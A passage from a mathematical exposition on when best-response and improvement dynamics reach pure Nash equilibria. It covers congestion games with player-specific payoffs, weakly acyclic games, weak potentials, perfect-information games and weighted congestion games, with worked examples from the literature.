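The chain stops at an equilibrium. By the lemma, those who arrived somewhere during the chain don't want to move. Those who stayed at the overfull place don't want to move either, because otherwise the chain would have continued. Everyone else is still at a place with its base number of people. They already preferred staying there to joining any other place at its base number, and no place has fewer people than that.

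Ackermann (2009), in *Nash Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Congestion Games*, states the argument as a rule that after each move, every player would be content if they ignored the one extra player at the overfull place. Adding all n players one at a time takes at most 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 steps, counting each player's entry as a step.

In the three-player example, the players' first choices are all different, so nobody is displaced and the order of entry makes no difference. Player 1 takes place 3, player 2 takes place 1 and player 3 takes place 2, which gives the equilibrium (3, 1, 2).

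As an example of a chain, suppose we add a player 4 with the same payoffs as player 1. By the formula, a place with three people gives −4 to those who rank it first and −2 to those who rank it second. Player 4 would get −2 by sharing place 3 and −1 by sharing place 2, so player 4 enters at place 2.

| Event | Places of players 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Overfull place | Mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 4 enters at 2 | 3, 1, 2, 2 | 2 | −1 |
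| Player 3 leaves 2 for 1 | 3, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | −2 to −1 |
| Player 2 leaves 1 for 3 | 3, 3, 1, 2 | 3 | −2 to −1 |
| Player 1 leaves 3 for 2 | 2, 3, 1, 2 | 2 | −2 to −1 |

The chain has now displaced each of the original players once. Place 2 is overfull again, as it was after player 4 entered, but it now holds players 1 and 4, who would both rather share it than share place 3. Players 2 and 3 are alone at their second choices and would have to share their first choices if they moved there. No player can gain by moving, so this is an equilibrium.

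### From any starting profile

This procedure starts with no players, but in a real game all the players are present from the start and may be in any places. Milchtaich's second theorem covers this case. It shows that with n players and r places, from every profile at least one best-response path reaches an equilibrium in at most r·n(n + 1)/2 moves.

The proof starts with every player's strategy fixed and frees the players one at a time. Suppose the players freed so far are all playing best responses, and the next player, once freed, switches to a best response. The strategy they switch to then has too many players, as before, but the one they left now has a vacancy. The path continues in two stages.

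In the crowding stage, players leave the overfull place one after another, as in the first proof. Each moves at most once, so if k players have been released, this stage takes at most k moves. If a player fills the vacancy along the way, the second stage is unnecessary.

**Filling the vacancy.** Otherwise, a player may now gain by moving into the vacancy. This leaves a new vacancy, which another player may want to fill, and so on. We say a place is full when the vacancy is somewhere else. Each mover leaves a full place, and the place they join becomes full when they arrive. Each move therefore takes a player to a place that, when full, gives them a higher payoff than the place they left did when full. Players can never return to a place they have left, so each moves at most r − 1 times, and there are at most k(r − 1) moves in total.

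No place rises above its full number during the second stage, so the crowding does not start again. The two stages together take at most rk moves, and summing over k = 1, 2, …, n gives the bound.

Suppose the three-player game starts at (2, 1, 1), which is on the cycle. Player 1 is released first and moves to place 3. Player 2 is released next and leaves place 1 to share place 3. This displaces player 1, who returns to place 2, reaching the equilibrium (2, 3, 1). Player 3 has no reason to move when released. The first two moves follow the cycle and the third leaves it. The theorem allows up to 18 moves here, but this path takes three. Player 2 could have reached the same equilibrium from the start in one move.

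The bound matters more in large games. A game in which 100 players choose among ten places has 10¹⁰⁰ profiles, but from each of them some path of at most 50,500 best responses leads to an equilibrium.

### How far the argument stretches

Ackermann extends the first proof to players who use several resources and whose cost is the sum of those resources' costs, provided that each player's possible sets form the bases of a *matroid*. For example, a player might choose any three resources from a list, or a set of links that connects all the points of a network without a loop. If one resource in a player's set becomes more crowded, the matroid condition ensures that the player has a best response that swaps only that resource for another. One extra user therefore causes at most one other user to leave for another resource, and the chain works as before.

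Without the matroid property, a player may have to replace one resource with two, and the extra crowding spreads. Ackermann shows that every family of sets without it (after removing any set that contains another) yields a two-player game with no equilibrium, if one may choose how the players' resources overlap. In the smallest case, player 1 uses either a alone or both b and c, and player 2 uses either b alone or both a and c. The players have these costs, first alone and then shared:

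| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 20, 21 | 12, 15 | 4, 10 |
| **Player 2** | 1, 21 | 5, 15 | 3, 10 |

If player 1 uses a and player 2 uses b, player 1 can cut its cost from 20 to 19 by switching to b and c. Player 2 can then cut its cost from 15 to 11 by switching to a and c. Player 1 can then go from 22 to 21 by returning to a, and player 2 from 24 to 5 by returning to b. The game has only these four profiles, and in each of them one player can lower its cost by switching, so it has no pure equilibrium.

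In another extension, each place has a ranking of the players and serves only the highest-ranked of those who choose it. Ackermann proves that an equilibrium exists here too, even when payoffs differ between players and rankings differ between places. *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities* (2024) reports an algorithm that finds one in on the order of n³r strategy changes, for n players and r places.

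The proof requires that crowding never helps anybody. Milchtaich and Zalkind, in *Games with Congestion-Averse and Congestion-Seeking Players*, drop this assumption and study identical places where some players avoid company and others seek it. With one player of each kind and two places, the game is Matching Pennies. In general, if there are n players, m places and s seekers, with at least one player of each kind, an equilibrium exists exactly when (n − 1)/m is a whole number or is less than s − 1.

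Their existence proof constructs an equilibrium explicitly. If (n − 1)/m is less than s − 1, all the seekers go to one place and the others spread evenly over the rest. If (n − 1)/m is a whole number k ≥ s − 1, one place gets k + 1 people, including all the seekers, and every other place gets k. Anyone who moved from the larger place would again be among k + 1 people, so neither an avoider nor a seeker there gains by moving.

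These games always have improvement cycles when there are three or more places. Suppose an avoider is at place 1, a seeker at place 2 and two more seekers at place 3. The seeker at place 2 joins the avoider, the avoider moves to place 2, the seeker follows, and the avoider returns to place 1. The cycle would break if that seeker chose its best response and joined the two seekers at place 3.

### What a potential gives that this argument does not

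If a game has a potential, play ends whatever order the players move in, but Milchtaich's theorem guarantees only that some order of moves ends at an equilibrium. At (2, 1, 1), for example, a move by player 2 ends play, while a move by player 1 may start an endless cycle. The right order has to come from outside the proof, either from a planner or by chance.

In return, the theorem bounds the length of the path it finds, and in large games this bound is far below the number of strategy profiles.

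Unlike an exact potential, adding players one at a time doesn't rank the equilibria, and it may be unable to reach some of them. In the three-player game, it always finds (3, 1, 2) and never (2, 3, 1).

With only two places, where Milchtaich's two-strategy proof already rules out improvement cycles, one can find every equilibrium without either method. *Nash Equilibria in Two-Resource Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Khanchouche, Sbabou and colleagues, 2024) uses only each player's ranking of the combinations of place and crowd. A player's limit is the largest group, counting the player, in which they would stay at place A instead of moving to B. In one of the paper's examples, six players have limits of 4, 3, 1, 3, 3 and 3. Five of them accept a group of three, but only one accepts a group of four, so every equilibrium has three people at A. These are the player with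 limit 4 and any two of the four players with limit 3, which gives six equilibria. If no player's ranking has ties, all the equilibria of such a game have the same number of people at each place.

A game with cycles can still have a function similar to a potential. *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* defines a *weak potential*, which has to rise only along some path from each profile to an equilibrium. One example is minus the smallest number of moves needed to reach an equilibrium. In the three-player game, this function is −1 at all six profiles of the cycle and 0 at the two equilibria, so it stays constant around the cycle and rises when a player's move leaves it.

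## Which games guarantee one path to equilibrium but not every path?

A game is *weakly acyclic* if every profile has at least one improvement path to an equilibrium, and *weakly acyclic under best responses* if every profile has at least one best-response path to one. Milchtaich's congestion games with player-specific payoffs meet the second condition. So do games of perfect information such as chess, games solvable by repeatedly deleting strategies that are never a best response, and games that have exactly one equilibrium no matter how one restricts the players' strategies.

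Every best-response path is an improvement path, so a game that is weakly acyclic under best responses is also weakly acyclic, but the converse is false. The table lists four conditions from strongest to weakest, each with a game from earlier sections that meets it but not the condition above it.

| Condition | Game that meets it but not the one above |
|---|---|
| No improvement cycle | – |
| No best-response cycle | Milchtaich's two players and three resources |
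| Weakly acyclic under best responses | Milchtaich's three players and three places |
| Weakly acyclic | Matching Pennies with the coin on its edge |

### Three operators and one destination

*On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, 2011) gives an example from internet routing. Three network operators have traffic for the same destination. Each can send it directly or hand it to one other operator (1 to 3, 2 to 1, and 3 to 2). Each operator most prefers the route through both of the others, then the direct route, then the route through only one other. The worst outcome is for all three to hand their traffic on, because it then circles and never arrives.

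Operator 1 therefore gains by handing traffic to 3 only if 3 hands it on to 2 and 2 sends it directly. The same condition applies to operators 2 and 3, with the roles rotated around the ring. In the only equilibrium, all three operators send their traffic directly.

Write {1} for the profile in which only operator 1 hands traffic on, {1, 2} for the one in which 1 and 2 do, and so on. Best responses can then cycle:

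{1} → {1, 2} → {2} → {2, 3} → {3} → {3, 1} → {1}.

Fabrikant and colleagues describe how a real network could get into this cycle. Suppose the link from operator 2 to the destination fails temporarily. Operator 2 then has to use operator 1, who sends directly, and operator 3 gets its favourite route through 2 and 1. This is the profile {2, 3}. When engineers repair the link, operator 2 goes back to sending directly and the cycle can begin.

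Play can leave the cycle. At {1}, operator 2 gains by handing traffic on, but operator 1 also gains by sending directly, which leads to the equilibrium. The same holds at {2} and {3}. Every other profile leads to one of these three within two moves, so the game is weakly acyclic under best responses.

### Potentials that rise along some path

A weak potential P has to rise with at least one available move at every profile that is not an equilibrium. *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* proves that the following statements about a finite game are equivalent:

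- From every profile, some path leads to an equilibrium.
- The game has a weak potential.
- One can forbid some of the moves, always leaving at least one at every profile that is not an equilibrium, so that the remaining moves never cycle.

The theorem holds for improvement moves and also for best responses, provided that "move" has the same meaning throughout.

Suppose every profile has a path to an equilibrium, and let D(s) be the number of moves in the shortest such path from s. If s is not an equilibrium, the first move on that path raises −D by 1, so −D is a weak potential.

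Suppose the game has a weak potential P, and only moves that raise P are allowed. By definition, every profile that is not an equilibrium has at least one allowed move. These moves can't cycle, because each one raises P.

Suppose such a rule exists. By the counting argument, a path that follows it can't go on forever. The path can stop only at an equilibrium, because the rule allows a move at every other profile. So every profile has a path to an equilibrium.

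In the routing game, the distance D to the equilibrium is the number of operators who hand traffic on. D alternates between 1 and 2 around the cycle. If only moves that lower D are allowed, operators can't start handing traffic on. At every profile except the equilibrium, some operator still gains by sending traffic directly, so play reaches the equilibrium within three moves.

A profile that maximizes a weak potential P must be an equilibrium, because otherwise some move would raise P. But the players don't have to follow the theorem's rule, and operator 2 gains by breaking it at {1}.

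### When chance picks the moves

Chance can take the place of the rule. Suppose that at every profile each available improvement move has a chance of at least ε of being the next one, whatever happened earlier. Let L be the largest distance from any profile to its nearest equilibrium. From any profile, the chance that play follows a shortest path to the end within L moves is at least εᴸ. If it doesn't, play is at some other profile, and the next L moves again have a chance of at least εᴸ of reaching an equilibrium. The chance that play is still going after mL moves is therefore at most

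(1 − εᴸ)ᵐ,

which shrinks to zero as m grows. Play reaches an equilibrium with probability one.

The bound is usually far above the true chance that play continues. In the routing game, L is 3, and if all available improvements are equally likely, ε is 1/3, so the bound after 30 moves is (26/27)¹⁰, or about 69%. If all three operators start by handing traffic on, two moves lead to a profile in which only one does. Play then has an even chance of stopping at every second move, so the chance that it lasts beyond 30 moves is 1 in 16,384.

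Le Roux (2014), in *On terminating improvement in two-player games*, points out that the converse holds and suspects that the equivalence was already known. If a random process reaches an equilibrium with probability one from every profile, then every profile must have a path to an equilibrium, since the process can only follow paths that exist. The process needs no memory of past play. If players move only to best responses, the game must be weakly acyclic under best responses.

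Play may cycle forever when the operators move in a fixed order, so a fixed order cannot replace a random one. If they move in the order 2, 1, 3, starting from {1}, each gains by switching at every turn and the cycle never ends. If they move in the order 1, 2, 3, play stops from any starting profile.

### Plans for decisions that nobody reaches

In a game of perfect information, players move in turn and see every earlier move. A player's strategy gives an action for every position where that player might have to move, including positions that play never reaches.

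Suppose player 1 chooses Left or Right, and then player 2 responds. After Left, player 2 chooses A, with payoffs (3, 2), or B, with payoffs (0, 3), where player 1's payoff is listed first. After Right, player 2 chooses C, with payoffs (1, 0), or D, with payoffs (2, 1). Player 2 has four plans, and "AD" means A after Left and D after Right.

| | AC | AD | BC | BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
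| **Right** | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

This game, which comes from *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, has a cycle of four best responses, each of which gains the mover 1:

(Left, BC) → (Right, BC) → (Right, AD) → (Left, AD) → (Left, BC).

At (Right, BC), player 2 gains by replacing C with D. Replacing B with A at the same time doesn't change player 2's payoff, because player 1 has chosen Right. But it makes Left worth 3 to player 1 instead of 0, so player 1 goes back to Left. If player 2 had replaced only C, play would have stopped at (Right, BD), which is the only equilibrium.

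A rule against such pointless changes removes all the cycles. A strategy is a *partial version* of a change if it makes some but not all of the same alterations to the old plan. The rule allows an improvement move only if it gives the mover a strictly higher payoff than every partial version would. The move from BC to AD breaks the rule because the partial version BD gives player 2 the same payoff.

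Whenever a player can improve, the rule allows some improving move. If an improvement breaks the rule, there is another move that makes only some of the same changes and gives the player at least as high a payoff. If that move also breaks the rule, it can be replaced in the same way. Each replacement changes fewer actions, so the process ends with a move that the rule allows. If the original move was a best response, so is the final one.

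Now suppose that the allowed moves could cycle.

1. Some actions change during the cycle. Among the positions where they do, choose one, v, with no other such position after it in the game.
2. Nothing that comes after v ever changes, so each action at v always leads to the same outcome. Let w(a) be what action a gives the player who decides there.
3. Suppose a move changes the action at v from a to b. Compare the new plan with the plan that makes all the same alterations except this one. That plan is either a partial version or, if nothing else changed, the old plan itself. The new plan pays strictly more in both cases.
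4. The two plans differ only at v. They can pay different amounts only if play reaches v, and then they pay w(b) and w(a). So w(b) is greater than w(a).
5. Every change at v therefore raises w, and the action at v can never return to what it was. But a cycle has to restore it, which is a contradiction.

Every finite game of perfect information is therefore weakly acyclic under best responses, as Kukushkin proved in 2002. If each player decides at only one position, a move changes a single action and can't be made in part. The rule then forbids nothing, so the game has no improvement cycle, as Kukushkin showed in 1999. In the example, the cycle would disappear if player 2's two decisions were given to two different players, each with player 2's payoffs.

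Backward induction also proves that these games have an equilibrium. It finds the best action at the last positions first and then works back towards the start. But an improvement path may stop at a different equilibrium. Suppose a firm stays out of a market because its rival plans to start a price war if the firm enters. This can be an equilibrium even if the price war would hurt the rival, because the rival never has to carry out the plan and so has no reason to change it.

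### Deleting strategies that are never a best response

Suppose we delete every strategy that is not a best response to anything the other players could do. Some of the remaining strategies may have been best responses only to deleted ones, so we repeat this until there is nothing left to delete. If every profile that remains is an equilibrium, deletion *solves* the game. It solves the Prisoner's Dilemma in one round, because cooperating is never a best response.

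Suppose Even and Odd play Matching Pennies while a third player controls a lamp. The third player gets 1 if the lamp is off and 0 if it is on. With the lamp on, Even and Odd get their usual payoffs. With the lamp off, each of them gets 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Keeping the lamp on is never a best response, so the first round of deletion removes it. The second round removes tails, leaving one profile, with both coins showing heads and the lamp off.

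Best responses can still cycle in this game, because Even and Odd can keep changing their strategies in response to each other forever if the third player never switches off the lamp.

The proof that some path still ends uses the *height* of each strategy, which is the number of rounds it survives. Here the heights are 0 for lamp on, 1 for tails, and 2 for heads and lamp off. The height of a profile is the sum of its strategies' heights. *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* uses the average instead, which ranks profiles the same way. Let m be the number of rounds.

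1. Take any profile, and a player whose strategy has the lowest height in it, k. If k = m, every strategy has survived, so the profile is an equilibrium.
2. If k is less than m, the next round deletes this player's strategy while all the others' strategies are still present. So it is not a best response to them.
3. Let the player switch to a best response. The others' strategies are present through the first k rounds, and a best response to strategies that are still present can't be deleted. It therefore survives round k + 1 as well, and its height is more than k.

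The profile's height rises at this move, so height is a weak potential for best responses. With n players the height can't exceed nm and rises by at least 1 at each such move, so from any profile some path of at most nm best responses reaches an equilibrium. In the lamp game, switching off the lamp raises the height by 2, while the cycle of Even and Odd only moves the height between 2 and 4.

The third player never moves in the lamp game's best-response cycle, and in any game that deletion solves, every such cycle must have at least one player who never moves. If all the players moved, each strategy in the cycle would be a best response to other strategies in it, and no round could delete any of them. At least two players must move in a cycle, so a two-player game that deletion solves has no best-response cycle. *On the IENBR-solvability of two-person finite games* (Iimura 2015) proves that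 deletion solves a two-player game exactly when the game has no best-response cycle and meets Nash's strong solvability condition, which requires, among other things, that combining players' strategies from different equilibria always gives an equilibrium.

For the same reason, taking turns in any order leads to an equilibrium in these games. Suppose everybody gets a turn in each lap and plays a best response, keeping their present strategy if it already is one. After one lap, every strategy in play has survived the first round of deletion, after two laps the second, and so on, so play is at an equilibrium after m laps. Deletion does not solve the routing game, where play in the order 2, 1, 3 can go on forever, because each of its six strategies is a best response to some choice of strategies by the other players.

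### Exactly one equilibrium in every subgame

A *subgame* here is the game that remains if some players lose some of their strategies. Fabrikant and colleagues prove that a game is weakly acyclic under best responses if every subgame has exactly one equilibrium. The routing game meets this condition. For example, if operator 1 must hand traffic on, the only equilibrium is {1, 2}.

Their proof is by induction on the size of the game. Let e be the equilibrium of the whole game, and suppose the theorem holds for all its smaller subgames. Suppose also that, from some profile s, no sequence of best responses reaches e. Let G be the subgame containing only the strategies that appear in profiles reachable from s by best responses.

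**Every strategy in e appears in G.** Let j be a player with at least two strategies. Best responses from s reach some profile where j plays its strategy in e. Fixing that strategy leaves a smaller game in which e is still an equilibrium and therefore the only one, so best responses by the other players lead to e. Those players have the same options as before, so their moves are also best responses in the whole game, and e is reachable from s after all.

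**Suppose some strategy in e is missing from G.** Then G is smaller than the whole game and has its own equilibrium f, which best responses inside G reach from s. These are also best responses in the whole game, because at every profile reachable from s, the mover's best responses lead to other reachable profiles and so belong to G. Since f is not e, it is not an equilibrium of the whole game, and some player can gain by switching to a best response. The new profile is reachable, so that best response also belongs to G. Then f is not an equilibrium of G, which is a contradiction.

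Yamamori and Takahashi (2002) proved in *The pure Nash equilibrium property and the quasi-acyclic condition* that a two-player game is weakly acyclic under best responses if every subgame has at least one equilibrium, even if some have several. With three players, extra equilibria can prevent this. The paper gives a game with three strategies per player that has an equilibrium in every subgame but is not weakly acyclic under best responses. Fabrikant and colleagues noticed that, from some profiles of that game, improvement moves can't reach an equilibrium either.

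Fabrikant and colleagues give a smaller example with ties. Three players stand in a ring, and each is either in or out.

- If everybody is out, all get 2.
- If one player is in, the next player round the ring gets 1 and the others get 2.
- If two players are in, the one who stands directly before the other gets 1, and the others get 2.
- If all three are in, all get 0.

From {1}, player 2 gains by joining, then player 1 gains by leaving, then player 3 gains by joining, and so on through the same six profiles as in the routing game. Here, however, no improving move leaves the cycle. A player alone in the ring gets 2 whether they stay or leave, so they gain nothing from the move that leads to the equilibrium.

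Every subgame still has an equilibrium. If nobody has to be in, it is the profile with everybody out. If player 1 has to be in and the others are free, it is {1, 2}, since player 1 would like to leave but can't. The induction fails because a subgame can have more than one equilibrium. With player 3 kept out, the game between players 1 and 2 has two equilibria, {2} and the profile with everybody out. Players 1 and 2 can stop at {2}, and once player 3 is free again, player 3 joins and the cycle continues.

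Fabrikant and colleagues also determine how far ties explain the failure. Without ties, having at least one equilibrium in every subgame guarantees a path to equilibrium in three-player games where one player has two strategies and another has two or three. This condition is not enough in general if all three players have at least three strategies, if two of them have at least four, or if there are more than three players, even with only two strategies each. In their four-player example, a similar cycle runs around the ring, and a player who steps off it alone loses. Everybody is in at the equilibrium, and at least two players would have to change strategy to reach it from any profile in the cycle.

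None of this extends to weakly acyclic games in general, whose subgames may have no pure equilibrium. For example, if player 2 in the perfect-information game may use only the plans BC and AD, the four remaining profiles form the cycle.

### Best responses that cannot get out

The zero-sum game in which Biggar and Shames found an equilibrium that best responses can miss is called the Inner Diamond.

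| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | −3, 3 | −2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **B** | −4, 4 | 0, 0 | −6, 6 |
| **C** | −5, 5 | −6, 6 | 0, 0 |

The only equilibrium is (A, X). At (B, Y) the column player's best response is Z, which raises their payoff from 0 to 6. The row player then switches to C, the column player back to Y, and the row player back to B, which completes a cycle. Each switch raises the mover's payoff from −6 to 0 or from 0 to 6 and is the mover's only best response, so best-response play never leaves these four profiles.

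Players can leave the cycle by making improving moves that are not best responses. At (B, Y), the column player can switch to X, which gives 4 rather than the 6 from the best response. The row player then gains by switching from B to A, and play stops at (A, X). Each of the other three profiles in the cycle can also reach the equilibrium in two improving moves. The game is therefore weakly acyclic, but not under best responses.

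The Inner Diamond is as small as a two-player example can be. Fabrikant and colleagues prove that if one of the two players has only two strategies, a game with at least one pure equilibrium is weakly acyclic under best responses.

Biggar and Shames also consider *fictitious play*, in which players choose a best response to the whole record of the opponent's past choices instead of the latest one. Fictitious play is known to converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games, so in the Inner Diamond it ends up at (A, X) instead of staying in the best-response cycle.

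Le Roux states that in any two-player game with directly opposed interests and an equilibrium, at most three improvement moves are needed to reach one. This is true if no player is ever indifferent between two of their own strategies. Let v be the row player's payoff at the equilibrium. If the row player has less than v, they can gain by switching to their equilibrium strategy. If the column player is not already using theirs, the row player now gets more than v, so the column player gains by switching too, and play stops at the equilibrium. If the column player is doing worse than at the equilibrium, the same two moves work in the opposite order. If the row player has exactly v somewhere else, one extra improvement is needed to reach one of these cases.

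The claim is false for games with ties. Suppose two players play Matching Pennies, but each can also call the game off, in which case both get 0. The only pure equilibrium is for both to call it off. If only one player has called it off, the other gets 0 whatever they do, so they gain nothing by calling it off too. The player who called it off can instead win a penny by showing the right side of the coin. No improvement move leads to the equilibrium, so the game is not weakly acyclic, and players who start anywhere else keep moving forever.

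## When do these arguments fail altogether?

All the arguments so far prove that a pure equilibrium exists, so none of them can work in a game without one. Matching Pennies has no pure equilibrium, but its players have opposite interests. A game may also have none when players only want to avoid crowds. This can happen with just three players and three places, if some players add more to the crowding than others.

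### Three players of different weights

In a *weighted* congestion game, each player has a weight, and the payoff at a place depends on the total weight n of the players there. In an example by Milchtaich, players 1, 2 and 3 have weights 1, 2 and 3.

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | −10 | 1/(15n) + 1/4 | 1/n |
| **Player 2** | −10 | 1/n − 3/20 | 1/n |
| **Player 3** | 2/(3n) | −10 | 1/n |

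No player stays at a place with a payoff of −10, so each player effectively has two options. We call place 3 "right" and the player's other option "left". The next table gives the payoffs from both. Where a cell has two numbers, the first applies if the remaining player is on the left and the second if that player is on the right.

| Player choosing | Situation | Left pays | Right pays | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
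| 1 | Player 3 is left | 0.272 or 0.317 | 1 or 0.333 | Right |
| 1 | Player 3 is right | 0.272 or 0.317 | 0.25 or 0.167 | Left |
| 2 | Player 1 is left | 0.183 | 0.5 or 0.2 | Right |
| 2 | Player 1 is right | 0.35 | 0.333 or 0.167 | Left |
| 3 | Player 2 is left | 0.222 | 0.333 or 0.25 | Right |
| 3 | Player 2 is right | 0.222 | 0.2 or 0.167 | Left |

Player 2 always does best by doing the opposite of player 1, player 3 by doing the opposite of player 2, and player 1 by doing the opposite of player 3. As with Kukushkin's three suppliers, the three players can't all do this at once, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

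The example needs both unequal weights and payoffs that differ between players. If all three weights are 1 and the formulas stay the same, there is a pure equilibrium with players 1, 2 and 3 at places 3, 2 and 1, respectively. They get 1, 0.85 and 0.67, and could get at most 0.28, 0.5 and 0.5 by moving. If the weights stay at 1, 2 and 3 but all players have the same payoff formulas, 2/(3n), 1/n − 3/20 and 1/n at the three places, there is a pure equilibrium with players 1, 2 and 3 at places 1, 2 and 3, respectively.

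Milchtaich's proof about the worst payoff on a cycle covers every game of the second kind, as long as each player uses one resource. His theorem for two strategies and his proof that best responses cannot cycle with two players also hold with weights, so the example is as small as it can be. The example also limits what he could conclude about how animals choose where to feed. Biologists have observed that individual sticklebacks, mallards and goldfish differ in how well they compete for food, and if such animals choose among more than two feeding places, there may be no stable way to divide them.

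Milchtaich (2009), in *Weighted Congestion Games With Separable Preferences*, examines whether an equilibrium must exist when a player's taste for a place either adds to the effect of congestion or multiplies it. The answer depends on the exact form of the preferences.

### Common costs on several resources

Common payoffs guarantee a pure equilibrium when each weighted player uses a single resource, but not when players can use several. In *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, Harks and Klimm (2012) give an example with no pure equilibrium. It has six resources, each of which costs x³ when the total weight on it is x. Player 1 has weight 1 and uses either resources 1, 2 and 3 or resources 4, 5 and 6. Player 2 has weight 2 and uses either 1, 2 and 4 or 3, 5 and 6. Player 3 has weight 1 and always uses 3 and 4.

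| Player 1 uses | Player 2 uses | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 27 + 27 + 8 = 62 | 27 + 27 + 27 = 81 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3, 5, 6 | 1 + 1 + 64 = 66 | 64 + 8 + 8 = 80 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 3, 5, 6 | 62 | 81 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 4 | 66 | 80 |

(Harks and Klimm also multiply each player's cost by the player's weight, which changes none of the improvement moves.)

In the first and third rows, players 1 and 2 share two resources. In the others they share one, which player 3 also uses. Player 1 prefers to share two and player 2 prefers to share one, so their best responses cycle through the four profiles, as Even's and Odd's do. Player 3 has no choice to make, but without player 3 both of the others would rather share one resource than two, and the game would have an equilibrium.

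To see where the conflict comes from, let c be the cost function and set

g(x) = 2c(x) − c(x + 1).

Sharing two resources instead of one changes the cost of a player of weight w by g(3) − g(w). With cubes, g(1) = −6, g(2) = −11 and g(3) = −10, so the change is −4 for player 1 and +1 for player 2. The signs differ because g falls and then rises. If g only rose or only fell, both players would prefer the same number of shared resources, and the game would have a pure equilibrium.

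### Which cost functions guarantee an equilibrium

Harks and Klimm prove that almost every cost function leads to a conflict of this kind in some game. They consider sets of continuous cost functions, and ask which sets guarantee an equilibrium whatever the players' weights and strategies are. For games with three or more players, there are only two kinds:

- sets of affine functions, c(x) = ax + b, where a and b may differ between resources;
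- sets of exponential functions, c(x) = ae^(φx) + b, where a and b may differ between resources but φ may not.

The proof that nothing else works has three steps.

1. Suppose a cost function rises and then falls, or the reverse. One can then find two weights such that one player would rather be alone on a resource with this cost and the other would rather share it. With two such resources to choose from, the players are in Matching Pennies.
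2. By using several copies of a resource and adding players who have only one strategy, one can make the two players' choice depend on a combination such as g. Every function of the form a₁c(x) + a₂c(x + δ), where a₁ and a₂ are whole numbers and δ is positive, must therefore only rise or only fall.
3. This is possible only if, for each δ, there are constants A and B with c(x + δ) = A·c(x) + B for all x. Each time the load grows by δ, the increase in cost is then A times the previous increase. If A is 1, the cost follows a straight line, and otherwise it follows an exponential curve.

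With two players, the guarantee holds for a larger family of cost functions. Each function must be monotonic, and any two non-constant functions must be rescaled and shifted versions of each other. For example, two players always have an equilibrium if every resource has the cost function x³.

These results are about which cost functions guarantee an equilibrium, so a particular game with cubic costs may still have one. But the guarantees do not cover the functions that engineers use most. Road planners commonly assume that travel time grows with the fourth power of traffic, and a standard formula for the delay at a network link is 1/(u − x), where u is the link's capacity. For each of these functions, Harks and Klimm's theorem yields a three-player game that has no equilibrium, even though every resource has the same cost function.

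Their theorem also implies that any set of continuous functions that guarantees an equilibrium for all weights and strategies rules out improvement cycles.

*Pure Nash Equilibria in Resource Graph Games* (Harks, Klimm and Matuschke, 2020) answers the same question for games where the cost of a resource may also depend on the load on other resources.

### Potentials for weighted players

Rosenthal's sum can fail for weighted players because its value can depend on the order in which they arrive. Suppose a car of weight 1 and a lorry of weight 2 use a road, and we multiply each arrival's cost by its weight. If the road costs x³ at load x, the sum is 1 + 2 × 27 = 55 when the car comes first and 2 × 8 + 27 = 43 when the lorry comes first. If the road costs x, both orders give 7.

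In general, if a resource costs ax, every order gives

(a/2) × [(total weight)² + sum of the squared weights].

When a player moves, the sum of these terms over all resources changes by the player's weight times the change in their cost, so the sum is a weighted potential. It is the simplest case of a family of functions in Caragiannis and Fanelli (2019), *On approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games with polynomial latencies*. A constant b in a resource's cost adds b times the total weight on that resource to its term.

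Harks and Klimm credit the affine case to Fotakis and colleagues and the first exponential case to Panagopoulou and Spirakis. For exponential costs with φ positive, one potential is the sum over all resources of ae^(φx) plus b(1 − e^(−φw)) for each user of weight w. When a player of weight w moves, the potential changes by 1 − e^(−φw) times the change in the player's cost. The resources need a common φ because otherwise this factor would depend on the resource as well as the player, and the gains and losses from one move would no longer combine into a multiple of the change in the player's total cost.

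### When there may be no equilibrium

Outside these families, one has to examine each game individually, which can be hard. Dunkel and Schulz, in *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games*, prove that deciding whether a weighted network congestion game has a pure equilibrium is strongly NP-hard. If each player has to send all their traffic along one path, this holds even for a fixed number of players.

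Restricting the players' strategies can restore the equilibrium. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking proved that weighted players with common, non-decreasing costs always have an equilibrium if each player's possible sets form the bases of a matroid, so that players can swap resources one at a time. The cubic game lacks this structure because player 1 has to replace all three resources at once. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games with Complementarities and Beyond* (Takazawa, 2024) extends the result to costs that depend on exactly who uses a resource, and to players who combine the costs of their resources in other ways, such as counting only the highest. The matroid property guarantees an equilibrium with weights or with personal payoffs, but not with both. In Milchtaich's counterexample, players of weights 1, 2 and 3 use only one place each, which is the simplest matroid. Milchtaich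 has also identified all the networks that guarantee an equilibrium for weighted traffic between a single origin and destination.

Another response is to accept an approximate equilibrium. A profile is a *ρ-approximate equilibrium* if no player can reduce their cost by more than a factor of ρ by moving alone. In the cubic game, player 2 can only reduce their cost from 81 to 80, a factor of 1.0125, so two of the four profiles are 1.0125-approximate equilibria.

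Suppose costs are polynomials with no negative coefficients and highest power d. Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games*, proved that a d!-approximate equilibrium always exists, by comparing the game with a similar one that has a potential. Caragiannis and Fanelli later reduced the factor from d! to d, and their potential gives less than d in some cases. For a resource that costs ax², it is

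a × [⅓ (total weight)³ + ⅔ (sum of the cubed weights)].

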